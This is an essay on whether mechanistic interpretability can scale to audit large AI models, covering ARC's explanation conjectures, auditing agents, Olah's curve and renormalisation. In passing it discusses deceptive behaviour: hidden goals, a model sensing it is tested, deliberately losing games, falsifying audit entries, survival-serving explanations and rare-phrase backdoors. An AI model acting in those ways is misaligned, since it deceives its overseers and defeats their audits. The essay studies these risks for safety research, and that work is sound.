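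One common reply is that AI systems can write and read the explanation for us. Another is that an audit may need only a tiny part of it. If the machinery for deception made up a millionth of the model, the relevant part of the explanation would come to ten megabytes, or about a week of reading. But somebody would first have to find that part and have good reason to think that the rest doesn't matter. A developer who wants to train a model against its own explanation needs much more of the explanation, because training could move the deception into whatever it leaves out.

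### Explanations short enough for people

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues instead that too much information overwhelms the reader, so an explanation can't grow beyond a certain length and has to leave out more as models grow. A page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits. A model with 175 billion weights is over 100 million times that long, and a ten-terabyte model is over three billion times that long.

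These ratios overstate the problem if the number of weights is a poor guide to how much there is to explain. The rule for modular addition is nine characters long, no matter how large the network that learned it. Sarkar himself thinks losing the race is less serious than it sounds, because people explain their own behaviour without describing their neurons. An employee who arrives late can just say that the bus was cancelled, because the listener already knows how commuting works and only wants to know what was different today.

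An explanation like that is useful for a single decision, but nobody could use it to work out what the employee will do next week. It also depends on the explainer's honesty, and Sarkar suggests that a future model might come to favour explanations that help it survive, or manipulate users with explanations adapted to keep them engaged.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are pessimistic for a related reason. They compare neural networks to complex systems such as weather and brains, whose behaviour scientists can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and they doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into something a person can grasp. They recommend working from the top down, looking for patterns of internal activity that correspond to high-level properties such as honesty. They make a good argument against a complete account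 that people can read, but it has little force against a long account that only computers use. The method they recommend is itself a way to get a partial account.

### AI systems as writers and readers

Language models already write many of the explanations that researchers use, but the quality is uneven. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used language models to describe the weights of a network trained to be readable, but obtained reliable descriptions of only a small share of them.

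*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI agent on a task closer to a real audit. Researchers had trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, and the agent had to discover it by questioning the model and inspecting its features. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current agents would probably do better, but these rates are far below what a safety case would require.

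Some of the checking doesn't depend on trusting the writer, because a program can test whether a description predicts when a feature will be active on new text. People still have to choose the text and decide how much error is acceptable, and they can inspect only a sample of the results. If they check 3,000 random entries in a manual of 500 million and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one entry in a thousand is wrong. That still allows for nearly 500,000 wrong entries. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a single entry that an AI system had falsified on purpose.

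Judgements about what is dangerous may be harder to check than the descriptions. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says people may be unable to tell whether AI assistants have found a real threat or are raising a false alarm.

### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations that are meant for an algorithm to use rather than for people to read. It wants to use them to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This plan depends on whether a computer can find the explanation with a reasonable amount of computation.

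ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* begins with the hope that explanations are smaller than models. If so, the explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would contain at most 175 billion numbers. If both the model and the explanation were found by exhaustive search, finding the shorter explanation would take no longer than finding the model, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Real training changes the weights in small steps, and the hope there is that each small change to the model requires only an equally small change to the explanation, so a computer could learn both in parallel.

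ARC rejects this hope, using the Game of Life as a counterexample. In this cellular automaton, recognisable objects form and move around a grid. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in how a large grid develops might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, which the explanation would have to describe. An exhaustive search through 250-bit patterns takes 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, times as long as one through 200-bit rules. More complicated regularities could need even longer explanations, while the rules stay the same length.

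The proposed repair counts the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders can create a noticeable correlation in a random grid only if the grid is large enough for them to arise often. Suppose a glider and the empty space around it take up 25 cells. If live and dead cells are equally likely, this arrangement occurs at about one position in 34 million, so a grid of a billion cells would start with about 30 of them. Searching through as many random cells as the model simulates would therefore also find gliders.

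A given arrangement of 250 cells would practically never occur by chance, so it could affect the grid's behaviour only if the rules or the starting state tended to produce it. If the rules did, a search could find it by running the same simulation. If the starting state did, whoever chose that state had to find the pattern first.

ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. At the time, it had no strong argument that this holds in the worst case and no compelling counterexample.

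### Competing with random samples

The Alignment Research Center has since replaced this with a more precise conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The squared error of this estimate is typically the variance of the output divided by N. The conjecture is that, for every trained network, some explanation at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same computing time:

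average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ (1/N) × average variance of the output

The algorithm must work from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. An explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, so the averages cover many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list all the answers. A second version of the conjecture adds that finding the explanation takes at most a constant multiple of the computation used in training. If it took the same amount as training, a developer would need twice as much computation in total.

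An explanation that uses structure can match the accuracy of random sampling with far fewer samples. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas observing a single catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸.

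The new conjecture again limits the explanation to roughly the model's length, which at first makes the Game of Life look like a counterexample. One possible answer is that the algorithm also gets as much time as N runs of the model take, so it could search for gliders itself. The explanation would then need to describe only what this search can't find.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has met its goal for untrained networks made only of MLP layers with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that summarises the activity in each layer with averages, variances and higher-order correlations, then calculates how the next layer will change them, without running the network on any input.

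In theory, the time saved over random sampling grows in proportion to the width of the layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best versions of the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations for the same accuracy. For rare events, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%, using only the computation needed for N samples. In practice it often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimized it for real hardware.

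Its accuracy gets worse with depth. ARC has sponsored a public contest on this, and AIcrowd announced in June that the target networks would have 32 layers instead of eight (*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

A random network has learned nothing, so it needs no explanation beyond its weights. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, since training starts from a random network. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. Complicated correlations that are negligible in a random network can become important during training, and the explanation would have to indicate which ones to track.

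The trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection released in January 2026, show how far interpretability still has to go. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest member has 10 weights, takes two numbers as input and is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC explained this network by dividing its possible inputs into regions where it is linear and checking them one by one. The checks amount to about 40 bits and predict the error rate almost exactly.

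The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this approach soon stops working. ARC used symmetries to shorten the analysis of a network with 32 weights, and believes it more or less understands that network. The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its units track the largest number so far, or the largest with one entry left out. But most of the others have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the errors from approximating the units add up. ARC could not use its partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy as well as random sampling does, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

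This is a much stricter test than most interpretability research applies. ARC's researchers could describe several of the parts and build a more accurate network by hand from the same idea, yet they didn't count the original as explained. The example suggests that a complete account can be hard to find even when the network would fit on a page, but it is poor evidence about whether an auditor could find one dangerous mechanism in a large model.

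Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. But he thinks there is a less than even chance that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within a year.

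### Facts from outside the network

Critics of the plan point out that some of what a language model does has no explanation inside it. A model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and within the model this is a bare fact. If an explanation may assume such facts, it might also assume that the model behaves well whenever somebody tests it, which is what needs explaining. If it may assume nothing, the search could waste effort on things the model never knew. For example, if a model had learned separately that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, a search for the deepest explanation would try to derive both from gravity.

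ARC currently proposes separating facts about the data from the computation that uses them. A network that plays chess against a known program involves no outside facts, so ARC expects to explain all of its behaviour. For a model that has learned from real text, the explanation would take simple regularities in the text as given and derive the model's performance from them. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts shouldn't use it as a starting point. The separation seems plausible in principle, but nobody has yet shown that a computer can carry it out for a large language model.

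In the discussion below his post, Christiano says that a successful explanation of a chess program would make it possible to estimate the program's chance of winning with less computation than playing out many games. If the program sometimes lost on purpose, the estimate would drop in those positions, but nothing in the explanation would be labeled "not trying". Understanding why the estimate dropped would require another kind of explanation. Another commenter objects that no analysis of a model's computation can determine which outcomes people should count as harmful. The plan could therefore provide useful predictions, but people would still have to choose which outcomes to predict.

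### Olah's curve

A larger model's concepts might be clearer, which could make it easier to explain than all these arguments assume. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety*, reports a conjecture by Olah, a pioneer of neural network interpretability, that very simple models are easy to understand and somewhat more capable ones are harder, because they have only confused versions of the concepts they need. Interpretability would then improve as models approach human ability and their concepts become clearer, and worsen again as they develop concepts that people don't have.

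Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested part of the curve in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people images that strongly activated one unit of an image-recognition network and images that did not, then asked which of two new images would activate it. Across nine networks, neither larger models nor larger training sets made the task easier, and no newer network was easier to interpret than the 2014 network GoogLeNet. This counts against the predicted improvement, at least for single units. However, several concepts can share a unit, so the networks might have learned crisp concepts that didn't show up in the test.

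In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that are missing from human chess. After studying example positions, all four grandmasters in the experiment got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. People can evidently learn some superhuman concepts, but the experiment doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn, because the researchers had kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. They also taught the concepts only through examples, without putting them into words.

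### Explaining only what matters

Many researchers have stopped aiming for a complete account. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate, already included a call for immediately useful work, partly because a field stays healthier if outsiders can easily judge its results. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that feature dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection, and that researchers then gave up hope of one technique for everything.

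In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe moving away from complete reverse engineering. They choose a safety problem, find a measurable proxy task, and try the simplest method first. One of their examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often detected that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this detection and checked whether the model then behaved worse, which they could do without explaining the rest of the model.

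Work of this kind largely avoids the manual-size argument, because the length of the explanation depends on the problem rather than the model. Its weakness is that it can miss relevant mechanisms. For example, finding one mechanism for deception doesn't rule out a second. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them could widen with scale, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

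The usual measures of faithfulness may also become easier to satisfy as models grow. Bushnaq argues that the same output error probably corresponds to much more missing structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. With 95% of its circuits destroyed, GPT-4 could still get most common words roughly right, while the same damage might change GPT-2's predictions a lot. If he is right, an explanation could keep the same length and measured error from one generation of models to the next while covering a shrinking share of what they do. An error tolerance based on rare and difficult cases would be a better test for an auditor than average error over ordinary text.

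### Leaving out detail safely

Any partial account needs some assurance that what it leaves out won't matter. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose to get this assurance from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe the same system at different levels of detail. In a magnet, for instance, a physicist can replace each small block of spins with a single spin that points the way most of them do, then adjust the strength of the interactions so that the large-scale predictions stay the same. Repeating this strengthens some influences and weakens others, and the physicist can ignore those that fade because they are irrelevant to the magnet's large-scale behaviour.

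A similar method for networks might describe a "scientist" feature at a coarse level and separate features for Einstein and Turing at a finer one. It would also limit how much the finer detail can change the coarse description's predictions. If such a limit held, the coarse description could stay the same length while the model learned more of the finer detail.

The difficult part is limiting the combined effect of the details an explanation leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 10,000 details, each of which can move an output by 0.01. Their combined effect is about 1 if they push in random directions, but 100 if they all push the same way. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem with their compact proofs.

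Networks also lack an obvious equivalent of distance in a magnet, where it is clear which spins are neighbours. Greenspan and colleagues mention several candidates, such as the length of text over which a feature stays active, and suspect that the right scale combines more than one. They present the idea as a research agenda and hope for guarantees, or at least for warnings of when fine detail can't be ignored. A hidden response to one rare phrase would be a hard test. It would determine what the model does when the phrase appears, but a coarse description could easily omit it because it would account for almost none of the model's activity on ordinary text.
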